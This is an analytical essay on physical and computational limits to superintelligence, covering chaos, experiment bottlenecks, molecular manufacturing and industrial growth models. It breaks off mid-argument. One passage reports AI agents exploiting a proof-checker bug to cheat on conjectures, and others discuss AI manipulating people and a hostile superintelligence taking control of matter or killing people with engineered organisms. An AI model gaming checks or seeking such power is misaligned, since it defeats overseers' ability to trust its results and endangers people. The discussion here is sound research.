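
Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. One example is finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Twenty cities allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ different trips, and sixty allow about 7 × 10⁷⁹, which is close to the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody knows a method that avoids explosive growth in the work needed in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

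These bounds often matter less in practice than they appear to, because they apply to exact answers in the hardest cases. In 2006 a group of mathematicians found the shortest trip through 85,900 points, taken from a problem in chip manufacture, and proved that no shorter one existed. Their program used the regularities of that layout to rule out huge numbers of trips at once. For a delivery company, a route 1 per cent longer than the shortest is good enough. Similarly, no computer can calculate perfect chess play from the opening position, but programs have beaten the best human players since 1997.

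The bounds do matter for problems that somebody has made hard on purpose. A modern cipher may use a 256-bit key, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. Even if a computer could test each key with a single operation, at Forethought's efficiency limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, testing them all would take the Sun's entire output for about 3 × 10²³ years. A superintelligence would have to find a flaw in the cipher or steal the key, and stealing it is probably easier.

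Some supposed limits are unproved. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a conjecture that any method for solving certain logic puzzles takes time that grows exponentially with the puzzle's size in the worst case. Genewein and colleagues report that AI systems produced candidate refutations of it in 2026. If one of these is correct, some problems are easier than most experts assumed, though they may still be hard.

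Some limits on reasoning have been proved mathematically. Kurt Gödel showed that if a consistent set of axioms is rich enough for arithmetic and a computer could list it, some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from it. Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will ever stop. *Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) argues that an agent running on a computer also can't, in general, calculate how far ahead it can predict. These results rule out a method that works in every case, but they don't rule out solving many individual cases. Programmers, for example, routinely prove that a particular program will stop. People face the same limits and have still developed science.

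### How far ahead anyone can predict

Ignorance is a harder limit to get around, because every measurement has finite precision. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially. If the error starts at δ and grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) in each period τ, it reaches a size Δ that ruins the forecast after

*T* = τ ln(Δ/δ)

Measuring a million times more precisely divides the error δ by a million, which extends the forecast by τ × ln(1,000,000), or about 14τ. If τ is one day, the gain is about two weeks, and a further millionfold improvement adds only another two weeks.

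AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run prospects of AI, works through a simple case in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*. A ball bounces without friction between three round posts, each with a radius *R* of 2 centimetres and at least *L* = 5 centimetres from the next. If the ball arrives slightly off its intended path, it hits the post where the surface is tilted at a slightly different angle, and the reflection doubles that difference. By the next post, the error has grown by a factor of at least 2*L*/*R*, which is 5. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, exceeds 2 centimetres after 12 bounces, and the ball may then miss the post.

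Someone who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. Improving that precision a millionfold, down to the width of an atom, adds only about nine more. Quantum mechanics then prevents much further progress, because fixing the ball's position more exactly makes its speed less certain.

Weather is also chaotic. Heninger and Johnson (2023) report in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that detailed forecasts become useless after about ten days, when they do worse than historical averages for the place and season. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) extends the argument to people. Where networks of neurons behave chaotically, τ, the time a small error takes to grow by a factor of e, is typically less than a second, so measuring a brain a million times more finely would extend the forecast by less than 14 seconds. An AI might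 therefore be unable to manipulate someone by simulating their reactions far in advance. But much of what people do is predictable without a simulation, and that may be enough for a skilled manipulator.

Someone who can't predict a system may still be able to use it. A city's average climate can be predicted much further ahead than its daily weather. Expert pinball players catch the ball on the flippers and aim for ramps, avoiding the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic. A commenter on the forum version of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* therefore objected that the calculation doesn't show a limit on *skill*, even for human players. This seems right, because the 12-bounce limit applies to a ball that nobody touches.

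*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* extends the objection by arguing that people carry out long-range plans despite chaos, so chaos would keep a superintelligence from planning better than they do only if people had already found nearly all the regularities in the world. An agent can also control a chaotic system instead of predicting it. Rapid vibration, for instance, will hold a double pendulum upright. In the pinball example, a machine that could nudge the ball after each bounce would only have to correct a fivefold error each time. This kind of control needs continual contact with the system, so it lends little support to stories in which an AI says one clever sentence and sets off a chain of events leading to world domination.

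The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued more broadly that extra intelligence helps less with long-term goals, where everyone has to rely on rules of thumb. Their evidence includes Swedish data in which doctors and lawyers score higher on cognitive tests than mayors and chief executives. AI Impacts replies that finding good rules of thumb is itself difficult, and that companies may choose executives for charisma. It still accepts that chaos reduces the benefit of each further gain in intelligence.

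### Whether better reasoning can replace experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a reasoner far better than humans would need few experiments, because human scientists extract only a small part of the information in their data. In his 2008 essay *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky illustrated this with an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam. By the third frame, he wrote, it would have general relativity among the theories it was considering.

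The theory behind AIXI lends this some support. Leike and Hutter cite a result that if a program 1,000 bits long generates a sequence of 0s and 1s, AIXI's method of prediction makes at most about 1,000 mistakes on it, however long the sequence runs. So a small amount of evidence can be enough in principle. But the method weighs every possible program, which takes an impossible amount of computation. The apple is also poor evidence for relativity, because near the Earth's surface Einstein's theory differs from Newton's by about one part in a billion, far too little for a webcam to detect. A reasoner could think of relativity from those three frames but would need other observations to prefer it to Newton's theory.

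Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made the best-known case for the opposite view, also in 2008. He coined "thinkism" for the belief that enough thought can solve problems by itself. He argued that no intelligence could work out how the human body functions just by reading the existing literature, because the necessary facts aren't in it. Genewein and colleagues describe a related worry, the "abstraction barrier". They think it highly improbable that a modern AI model trained only on texts from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity. Their example concerns current training methods, so it is weaker evidence about a superintelligence of some other design.

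A project that takes 20 rounds of research, one after another, each with three months of planning and three months of experiment, would last ten years. Even instant planning would only cut that to five years, because the experiments would still take as long. A scientist who planned no faster than before, but chose experiments so well that only four rounds were necessary, would finish in two years. Kelly thinks the number of rounds can't fall very far, while Yudkowsky and Soares think it could fall almost to zero. How far it could fall surely varies between fields, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate this for a reasoner much better than any person.

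The philosopher David Thorstad raises a different difficulty in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). As a field's easy discoveries run out, each further advance takes more work. The standard example comes from a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which Genewein and colleagues cite. The study found that keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a chip now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s.

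Genewein and colleagues reply that an 18-fold increase in researchers is large only when the researchers are human. A company could run 20 times as many copies of an artificial researcher within hours by moving computers from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. The historical figures partly support their argument. The number of transistors on a chip grew roughly a millionfold while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, so progress can be enormous even when returns fall at this rate, if the workforce can grow quickly. However, the reply addresses only the thinking involved in research. The copies would still have to share laboratories and wait for results, and Genewein and colleagues accept that experiments can determine how fast research proceeds.

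### Amodei's middle position

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects the effects of superhuman intelligence to fall between two extremes, in a "messy admixture" that differs from task to task. He denies that it could transform the world at once, but he also finds it implausible that real-world data and social obstacles would limit it to adding very little.

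Amodei borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, hiring more pilots achieves little. He proposes applying the same idea to intelligence by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and over what period. He names five factors that can limit progress even when intelligence is plentiful: the outside world moves at its own speed, necessary data may not exist, some systems are too complex to predict, laws and habits restrict what people can do, and physics sets absolute limits. Because experiments often have to be done in sequence, he thinks a project such as curing cancer may have a minimum duration that no intelligence can shorten.

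Amodei nevertheless predicts that powerful AI would compress 50 to 100 years of biological research into 5 to 10, a tenfold acceleration. This figure is his own judgement and doesn't follow from the five factors, which are equally consistent with a threefold or thirtyfold acceleration.

Some readers thought Amodei too cautious. In a forum discussion of the essay, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a commenter argued that a superintelligence would learn more from each observation and build equipment that made experiments faster. The commenter suggested that humanoid robots alone might speed up laboratory work at least tenfold. This is a fair point about handling and waiting for staff, which take up a good deal of laboratory time, but it doesn't apply to delays in the process being studied. A robot can set up a ten-year test of a material quickly, but the test still takes ten years unless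 someone finds a reliable way to accelerate the wear.

### Mathematics and the laboratory in 2026

The AI results of 2026 give a first indication of which side is right. Mathematics is the field most favorable to pure thought, because it needs no experiments and a proof is usually much easier to check than to find. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, lets a computer verify each step. Genewein and colleagues list a proof by OpenAI's systems that the equations of fluid flow, with an outside force acting on the fluid, can break down in finite time. They also list the batch of manuscripts mentioned earlier, many with proofs in Lean, and a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than classical ones. Several of these results are still unconfirmed, and mathematicians may find errors in the ones that no program has checked.

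Software shows a similar pattern. In one example from the same list, AI systems found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system, confirmed them and drafted fixes. Testing whether a flaw is real takes only moments on a computer.

Progress can be fast in a field where results are easy to check, but it is only as trustworthy as the checker. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Others copied the trick, though some agents reported the cheating and organised a boycott.

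The list by Genewein and colleagues contains just one biomedical entry, a system that suggests new uses for existing drugs through competition among hypotheses. Google reported in 2025 that some of its suggestions for leukaemia had worked against cancer cells in a dish. People had to run those experiments, and drugs that work in a dish often fail in patients. The shortage of laboratory results on the list is only weak evidence, since Genewein and colleagues chose their examples to show what may soon become cheap, not to compare fields.

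DeepMind's AlphaFold, an older example, is the strongest case of computation replacing laboratory work. It predicts the shapes of proteins, each of which could once take a researcher months or years to determine. It learned from the many thousands of structures that laboratories had worked out over the previous half-century. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that existing data can hold a lot of unused information, and also Kelly's claim that the data have to come from experiments.

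This evidence best fits Amodei's position, because intelligence has produced quick results where answers are easy to check or the data already exist. It is a poor test of Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, which concerns a reasoner far better than any system of 2026. A more direct test would compare how many experiments laboratories need for each discovery with and without AI, and see whether the number keeps falling as the systems improve.

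## Manufacturing with atomic precision

Atomically precise manufacturing would build large products by guiding reactive molecules to chosen positions under the control of a program. Bostrom expected every capability on his 2003 list to follow from it, so its feasibility matters for much more than the price of goods. It is also a good case for judging how far theory can advance ahead of experiment, because theorists worked on the chemistry and machinery for decades while laboratories produced very few results.

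Eric Drexler first proposed the idea in a 1981 paper and made it famous in his popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986). He set out the engineering in *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

### A factory of molecular parts

In letters published in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), Drexler compares his design to an ordinary factory. His factory would fit on a desk and contain computers, conveyors and robot arms, with the smallest arms about 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) long.

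The feedstock is simple carbon compounds. Sorting devices pick out the right molecules and attach each one to a tool, leaving a reactive end exposed. A conveyor carries the tool to the growing part, and an arm moves the reactive end to a chosen spot, where it forms a bond. In one of Drexler's examples, a tool holds a carbon atom by a double bond. The arm pushes the atom into the workpiece, twists the tool by 90 degrees to break half of the double bond, and pulls away to break the other half, leaving the carbon behind. Larger arms then join small pieces into bigger ones until the product is finished.

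Chemists normally let molecules collide at random in a liquid or gas, and rely on differences in reactivity to get the product they want. Drexler's factory would instead control which molecules react by positioning them. Keeping all other molecules away would prevent most side reactions.

Open Philanthropy reproduces the book's list of expected capabilities, which includes these:

| Capability | Figure in *Nanosystems* |
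|---|---|
| Accuracy in positioning a reactive molecule | about 0.1 nanometres |
| Operations by each device | more than 10⁶ a second |
| Time to assemble a 1-kilogram object | less than 10⁴ seconds (under three hours) |
| Tensile strength of large components | more than 5 × 10¹⁰ pascals |
| Computing | 10¹⁶ instructions a second per watt |
| Time for production equipment to double | less than 10⁴ seconds |

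The tensile strength is roughly 25 times that of a very strong steel. The book's logic gates would dissipate less than 10⁻²¹ joules per switch, about a third of the Landauer limit at room temperature, so they could work only if they erased almost no information.

The high operating rates come mainly from small size. A part a million times smaller has a millionth of the distance to travel, so at the same speed it can repeat its motion a million times as often.

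A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. To place them all in 10⁴ seconds, a factory must place 5 × 10²¹ atoms a second. If each device places one atom at a time, a million times a second, the factory needs 5 × 10¹⁵ devices. The arm that Drexler designed has 4 million atoms, according to *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024). If made of carbon, 5 × 10¹⁵ of these arms would weigh only 0.4 grams, though conveyors, computers and cooling would add much more. No one could build that many devices individually, so the early ones would have to help make the rest.

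### Fat fingers, sticky fingers and water

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes (cage-shaped carbon molecules), thought such devices were physically impossible. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that an assembler would need a separate finger to control each atom near the reaction. Fingers are made of atoms too, so they would be too fat to fit into such a small space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger would not reliably detach.

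Drexler replied that no one had proposed such fingers. The atoms in a reactive molecule stay bonded to their neighbours, so a device only has to position the whole molecule. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without fingers.

Smalley took up this comparison in the letters that Baum presents. He wrote that enzymes work in water and therefore can't make silicon crystals, steel, or most other materials that modern technology depends on. Drexler answered that his factory would contain neither enzymes nor water. In his last letter, Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together will certainly cause a reaction, but usually not the desired one, which requires all the atoms involved to move along one particular path. He expected the reactions that work reliably by mechanical positioning to form "a very, very short list".

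Smalley's fat-finger argument fails because it concerns a machine that Drexler never designed. Stickiness is a real difficulty, since a tool must grip its cargo firmly and then release it at the right moment, but chemists can address it by choosing the right bonds. Smalley's most serious objection is that few reactions would work by positioning molecules mechanically, and only experiments can show how many do.

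Two official reviews left the matter open. The US National Academy of Sciences found no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but concluded that nobody could yet predict the speed, error rates and efficiency of such systems. It recommended funding experiments. Britain's Royal Society said it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that the machines were possible. Open Philanthropy notes that the Royal Society's two pages on the subject cite only the Drexler–Smalley letters, one other paper and one chemist's opinion.

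### What living cells prove

Cells contain molecular machines that build other molecular machines. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes algae as solar-powered factories a few thousandths of a millimetre wide that can double in number in less than a day. Inside them, ribosomes read instructions from messenger RNA and string amino acids together into the specified protein.

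Cells show that molecular machines can work reliably at ordinary temperatures, follow stored instructions and copy themselves from common materials. They also support one of the more startling figures in Drexler's *Nanosystems*, 10⁴ seconds (about 2.8 hours), since some bacteria double in about 20 minutes in a rich broth.

But a ribosome depends on water, which a machine in a vacuum could not do. Random thermal motion delivers its amino acids, and water helps the finished chain to fold by driving its oily parts inwards. The ribosome forms only one kind of bond, between about twenty standard amino acids, and the chain then folds itself into a three-dimensional shape. A dry machine would have to deliver every part and control every position. Ribosomes are also slow, adding about 20 amino acids a second in bacteria, compared with a million operations a second for Drexler's devices. The enzymes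 that do carry out a million reactions a second act on small molecules such as carbon dioxide and don't assemble anything.

Yudkowsky and Soares give two reasons why no organism builds with diamond, if diamond machinery is possible. First, natural selection works by small changes, each of which has to be useful when it appears. If a design needs five genes, and each is present in a tenth of the population, only one organism in 100,000 will have all five, which is too few for selection to favour the combination. Second, the forces that hold a folded protein together are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. This makes proteins weak but easy to evolve, because a random change often leaves a working protein. They add that cells can use proteins to make stronger materials, such as bone and the lignin in wood.

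Their explanation is plausible, so the absence of diamond organisms is poor evidence against diamond machines. But it provides no example of such a machine, so a case for stiff machinery in a vacuum has to rest on Drexler's calculations and on laboratory results.

### Heat, surfaces and chemistry

Richard Jones, a physicist who favours nanotechnology modelled on biology, is a more sympathetic critic than Smalley. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, on his blog Soft Machines, he writes that Drexler's book *Nanosystems* contains no obvious errors and breaks no physical law. But he believes that Drexler's supporters seriously underestimate the effects of thermal motion and surface forces, especially for machines that must work in ordinary conditions rather than in a very cold vacuum.

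Thermal motion is the easier of the two to estimate. If a part has a spring-like support of stiffness *s*, heat shakes it by a typical distance of

√(*kT*/*s*)

At room temperature, a tool on a support with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre wobbles by 0.02 nanometres. Neighbouring atoms in diamond are 0.15 nanometres apart, so the tool could target a single atom. With a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per metre, which is more typical of soft materials, the wobble is 0.2 nanometres and the tool could hit the wrong atom. This explains why Drexler wanted diamond-like materials. Rintamaki thinks *Nanosystems* already deals rigorously with Jones's concerns about positioning and errors.

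Surface forces are harder to dismiss. Shrinking a part a thousandfold in each dimension cuts its mass by a factor of a billion but its surface area by only a million. Surfaces that would slide past each other in a car engine may then stick together. Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, replied in the comments on the blog Soft Machines that stiff machinery could exploit superlubricity, in which two surfaces slide almost without friction because their atoms don't line up. Physicists have observed this effect between clean crystals. A factory would have to maintain it across huge numbers of moving parts, and stray molecules could disrupt it.

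Jones also complains that many vital components in *Nanosystems* are "black boxes", which have a function but no worked-out design. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, made a similar complaint about the chemistry in a long exchange with Phoenix. Phoenix argued that for many applications the choice of chemistry matters less than the ability to do engineering design. Moriarty replied that every proposed material would have its own surface problems. For example, when atoms are removed from a crystal, the remaining ones often rearrange themselves, so the surface may no longer be the one the next tool was designed for. Hydrogen-coated diamond is one of the few surfaces that stay in place, which supports Drexler's choice of it but also suggests that he had few alternatives.

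Moriarty (2005), in *Nanotechnology*, compared the missing chemistry to machine language, the basic instructions that every computer program depends on. He accepted the core idea of computer-controlled chemistry with single molecules but called the claim that it could make virtually anything "fundamentally flawed". Drexler told Open Philanthropy that his proposal doesn't include a device that can make any possible object, so the two men differ less on this point than their debates suggest. Moriarty also observed that nobody had yet carried out the simplest reaction in *Nanosystems*, the mechanical removal of a single hydrogen atom.

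### From moving atoms to building with them

In 1990, before *Nanosystems* appeared, researchers at IBM spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on a nickel surface at 4 kelvins. The xenon only rested on the surface, so the researchers didn't have to make or break strong chemical bonds.

Rintamaki reports that in 2003 a Japanese group used the tip of an atomic force microscope, which senses the force between a sharp point and a surface, to remove single silicon atoms from a silicon crystal and put others back. They worked at 78 kelvins in an ultra-high vacuum. Rintamaki regards this as one of the most important experiments in the field because it showed that mechanical force alone could break and form chemical bonds.

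Progress after that was slow. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two theorists who followed Drexler, simulated a tool that would place a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. According to *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a critical essay by a computational physicist, the pair bonded easily to the surface, but pulling the tool away tended to tear it off again. The simulated transfer failed four times out of five when germanium atoms held the pair, and every time when silicon atoms did. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time.

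Despite his doubts, Moriarty agreed to test such ideas in the laboratory. He told the essay's author that ten months of work on diamond had produced only a few poor images. Diamond surfaces are difficult to prepare, and diamond is so hard that it damages the microscope's tip, which then needs repair on another material. His group changed to silicon and managed to flip pairs of surface atoms mechanically, like a switch.

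The recent results come from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa where Freitas and Merkle now work with a large team of experimenters. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally maps a flat surface by measuring the tiny current between the surface and a sharp tip, but nobody knows exactly how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this problem. The company reversed the arrangement by using a silicon chip with a flat, clean end as the tip and placing tall molecules below it. Each molecule acts as a sharp probe that produces an image of the chip, and also serves as a tool. When one molecule has done its work, the operators move the chip over another, which can inspect the result and carry out the next step.

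Each molecule has three legs and a rigid cage with a germanium atom at the top. Two carbon atoms sit above the germanium, capped by an iodine atom. A voltage removes the iodine and leaves a highly reactive carbon end. The operators then set the voltage to zero and lower the chip in steps of 0.05 nanometres until the molecule reacts. In the 2025 experiments, at 4.4 kelvins, the molecule pulled a single hydrogen atom off the chip in 27 of 28 trials. Moriarty had identified this reaction as missing twenty years earlier.

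Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the same molecule to build carbon structures. They first removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip, so that the carbon could bond only there, and then pressed the molecule against the gap. As the two separated, the bond between germanium and carbon broke, leaving the two carbon atoms on the chip. They did this nine times to make an X of 18 carbon atoms. They also placed a second pair on top of a first to make a chain of four, a structure no one had reported before.

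In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried the same molecule on bare silicon. It left its pair of carbon atoms behind only about half the time and often removed a silicon atom instead. They replaced the molecule's germanium atom with a carbon atom, which binds the pair more strongly. The new molecule always removed silicon, and they used it to cut an L-shaped pattern about ten atoms in size.

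| Operation | Temperature | Successes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | 4.4 K | 27 of 28 (96%) | Barrera and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair on a prepared site | 4 K | 184 of 197 (93%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second pair beside it | 4 K | 71 of 73 (97%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend one pair to a four-carbon chain | 4 K | 45 of 49 (92%) | Cowie and colleagues |
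| Extend the other pair as well | 4 K | 27 of 32 (84%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 4 K | 107 of 197 (54%) | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with the new molecule | 4 K | 63 of 63 (100%) | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with the new molecule | 77 K | 100 of 100 (100%) | Blue and colleagues |

These results are impressive, though the list of reactions is still short. They favour Drexler's side of the argument with Smalley, because when conditions gave the wrong product, the researchers changed the site or the tool, as Drexler had said chemists would. They also bear out Moriarty's warning about surfaces. When Blue and colleagues removed silicon atoms from two neighbouring rows, the remaining atoms sometimes spontaneously paired up in a new position.

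The results come from preprints whose authors have all worked for the company, which holds patents on the method and hasn't released the underlying data. The researchers identified the products from microscope images and simulations, so confirmation by an outside laboratory would be valuable.

### The distance to a factory

Rintamaki divides progress toward atomically precise manufacturing into five steps: any mechanical chemistry, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler, and an object large enough to see. The Ottawa group has taken the first step and begun the second.

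Reliability would have to improve enormously. The four steps that place carbon on prepared sites, carried out in sequence, would produce the intended eight-atom pattern about 70 per cent of the time. No more than about 7 in every 10 million operations could fail if a factory placing one atom per operation were to make a million-atom part without error even half the time. Silicon removal succeeded in all 163 attempts, but that record is still statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2 per cent. Inspection and repair would relax the requirement, and Blue and colleagues did correct one error by removing a stray silicon atom.

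The method is also extremely slow, because the operators take a new image after every small movement, and each molecule delivers its carbon only once. Even placing a pair of carbon atoms every second, far faster than in these experiments, one microscope would take about 8 × 10¹⁷ years to make a kilogram. Much smaller arms could move faster, but no one has built one, and the Ottawa experiments don't show how to.

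### Protein design as another route

Drexler prefers to begin with biological materials. In the letters that Baum presents, he suggests using self-assembly to make molecular machines that work in a liquid. These machines would give some control over where reactions happen, and that control would be used to build better machines. Open Philanthropy found that Jones and the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone also considered soft materials more promising, while Moriarty preferred scanning probes.

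A protein designer chooses a shape and looks for a sequence of amino acids that will fold into it. A laboratory then makes DNA encoding that sequence, and ribosomes in living cells use it to produce huge numbers of copies, which is difficult with the microscope route. In 2003 David Baker's group at the University of Washington made a protein with a fold unknown in nature, and Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this line of work. AI programs have since made protein design much faster.

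A machine has to move as well as hold a stable shape. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Biotechnology and Synthetic Biology* (2026), researchers may need a lot of data beyond what AlphaFold learned from before AI can handle how proteins move. This suggests progress will be fastest for fixed structures such as scaffolds and containers.

Jones doubts that soft machines can be used to build hard ones. Proteins are too flexible to place single atoms on diamond, and they need water, which hard machines must work without. Designed enzymes might produce stiffer building blocks in water, and those might form the first rigid tools, but nobody has demonstrated this. Jones thinks soft nanotechnology may have a greater effect than the hard kind, and sooner, in computing, energy and medicine, where the strength of diamond matters less. If he is right, companies may have little reason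 to pay for hard nanotechnology even if it proves possible. Drexler expected governments to pay for it because he thought a country that failed to develop it would in effect be disarming.

### How much a superintelligence would change

The economist Robin Hanson accepts Drexler's physics but disputes the speed of the transition. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he objects that Drexler's only argument for a sudden arrival is that the finished technology would work quickly. Hanson guessed that the world had made 10 to 30 per cent of the necessary progress in the 27 years after *Engines of Creation*, and that the rest would take one to three centuries. At a constant pace, his percentages imply about 60 to 240 years, so the short end of his estimate is a little long. The percentages are hard to check because nobody has a measure of the total progress needed.

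One commenter replied that Hanson's estimate holds only if human minds do the work, and that advanced AI could make the work much faster. *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research* likewise limits a forecast to a world without such AI, and gives a "wild guess" of a 1 to 2 per cent chance that advanced nanotechnology will arrive within a couple of decades.

Yudkowsky and Soares assume that AI will develop molecular machines, which they use to illustrate how a superintelligence could become independent of human industry. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, they imagine an AI in charge of a biological laboratory. The AI uses ribosomes to make improved ribosomes, and then makes tiny factories that copy themselves and build other machines on instruction. Yudkowsky had earlier written about "diamondoid bacteria" that could spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone.

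*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* reports finding no scientific use of that phrase and concludes that research on diamond mechanosynthesis was "fairly dead". The Ottawa results have made this verdict out of date for mechanosynthesis in general, but not for diamond, because the new structures are built on silicon. The essay's more lasting point is that theorists overlooked the difficulty of getting a clear image of diamond, the practical problem that stopped the work at Nottingham.

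Simulation has also been an uncertain guide to the chemistry. In the work of Cowie and colleagues, a simple calculation put the difference in strength between the two competing bonds at only about 1 per cent and made the wrong one weaker, but a simulation of the whole movement predicted the right product. A superintelligence could avoid failures caused by poor design, but if most new surfaces behave unexpectedly, as diamond did, it would still have to measure each one.

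Yudkowsky and Soares's wider argument doesn't depend on diamond. A hostile AI could do enormous harm with engineered organisms made of ordinary protein, since existing bacteria and viruses already spread and kill. The criticism of hard nanotechnology therefore weakens the claim that a superintelligence would soon have complete control of matter, but has much less effect on the claim that it could be dangerous.

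## Self-reproducing industry and how fast it could grow

Industry could copy itself without atomic precision, since ordinary factories already make steel, motors, machine tools and most of what a new factory contains. They can't make workers, so the size of the workforce limits how fast industry can expand. If AI systems did the thinking and robots did the manual work, industry could build its own workforce, and output could double as fast as industry could copy its equipment. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought, divides this process into three phases, in the last of which output might double in days or weeks.

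### Why growth could accelerate

A standard formula in economics gives output *Y* as

*Y* = *A* × *K*^(1/3) × *L*^(2/3)

where *K* is capital (machines and buildings), *L* is labour and *A* is the level of technology. Doubling the machines while the workforce stays the same raises output by only 26 per cent, because 2^(1/3) is 1.26. The next doubling costs twice as much and again adds only 26 per cent, so investment in machines alone soon stops paying. But if robots can do the work, investors can double *K* and *L* together, which doubles output. That pays for twice as much investment, so the next doubling takes no longer than the last, and growth is exponential.

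Growth can be faster still if technology improves as the economy expands, because a larger economy has more researchers and more production experience. It will be slower if production depends on something nobody can make more of, such as land. Now let *K* include the robots, let ε measure how strongly technology improves with size, and let β be the share of output that depends on the fixed factor. Then

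growth of *K* per year = *cK*^(1 + ε − β)

where *c* is a constant. If ε is larger than β, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If β is larger, each takes more.

Suppose that β is zero, ε is one third and the first doubling takes a year. The second doubling then takes about nine and a half months, and the first ten take 4.4 years in total, for a thousandfold increase. The formula reaches infinity shortly before the end of the fifth year. No physical quantity can become infinite, so some limit must take effect first.

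Tasks that machines can't do are one such limit. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) argues that this limit would take effect late. If one task in 20 still needs people, workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, so production can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. If production doubles every year, that would take just over four years, and he expects engineers to have automated the remaining tasks by then. If one task in five needs people, production can grow only fivefold. The calculation also depends on the freed workers being able to learn the remaining tasks, which may well be the most skilled ones.

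Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reviewed three reasons to expect AI to speed up economic growth about tenfold and nine reasons to doubt it. A tenfold increase would raise the world economy's growth rate from about 3 per cent a year to 30, and the economy would then double every 2.6 years. They concluded that this was plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but that nobody should be very confident of it.

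### The historical record

Growth accelerated over most of history. The world economy doubled roughly once every 770 years between 600 BC and 1715, but it doubled in the 19 years to 2019, when output reached $74 trillion. David Roodman, in a report for Open Philanthropy, fitted a model of accelerating growth to the long historical record, and its median path reached infinite output in 2047. He didn't take this as a literal forecast, but concluded that any system whose growth rate rises with its size is inherently unstable.

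The acceleration has since stopped. World growth averaged more than 5 per cent a year in the 1960s and about 3 per cent in the 2010s, so the economy's doubling time rose from about 14 years to 23.

A common explanation of economic growth is that for most of history, more food supported more people, who produced more inventions, which produced more food. This loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. A workforce of machines could restore it, because investors would build more robots as output grew. Erdil and Besiroglu list this as their first reason to expect explosive growth.

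Sceptics instead take the slowdown as a sign that human thought may be only one bottleneck among many, since computers have surpassed people at calculation and memory since about 1950 and growth has slowed anyway. The slowdown is good evidence that automating *some* mental work doesn't cause explosive growth, but it is much weaker evidence about automating all of it, because people still had to do the remaining tasks.

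### Forethought's three phases

In the first phase, AI directs human workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would make each worker about twice as productive and organisations about three times as productive, and that the number of manual workers would double as AI took over office jobs. Multiplying these gains gives 12, which they round to a tenfold rise in physical output within a few years. This phase has no doubling time because the rise happens only once.

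*The Industrial Explosion* bases the first two figures on studies of how much workers and firms differ in productivity. In manual jobs, workers three standard deviations above the mean (about the best one in a thousand) produce 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average. A reader objected that the very best may be much further ahead than a normal distribution implies.

The estimate for organisations looks too high. In the third part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder reports that a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry produces about 50 per cent more than the average plant from the same inputs. He attributes only a third of that gap to differences AI could remove, such as poor management. On this evidence, better organisation would raise a factory's output by about 15 per cent, far less than a threefold gain. Making ten times as many goods would also take roughly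 ten times as much steel and electricity, which better instructions can't supply.

In the second phase, robots replace the manual workers, and factories build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of about a year with present physical technology, although at one point they allow for a few years. They reach this figure in two ways:

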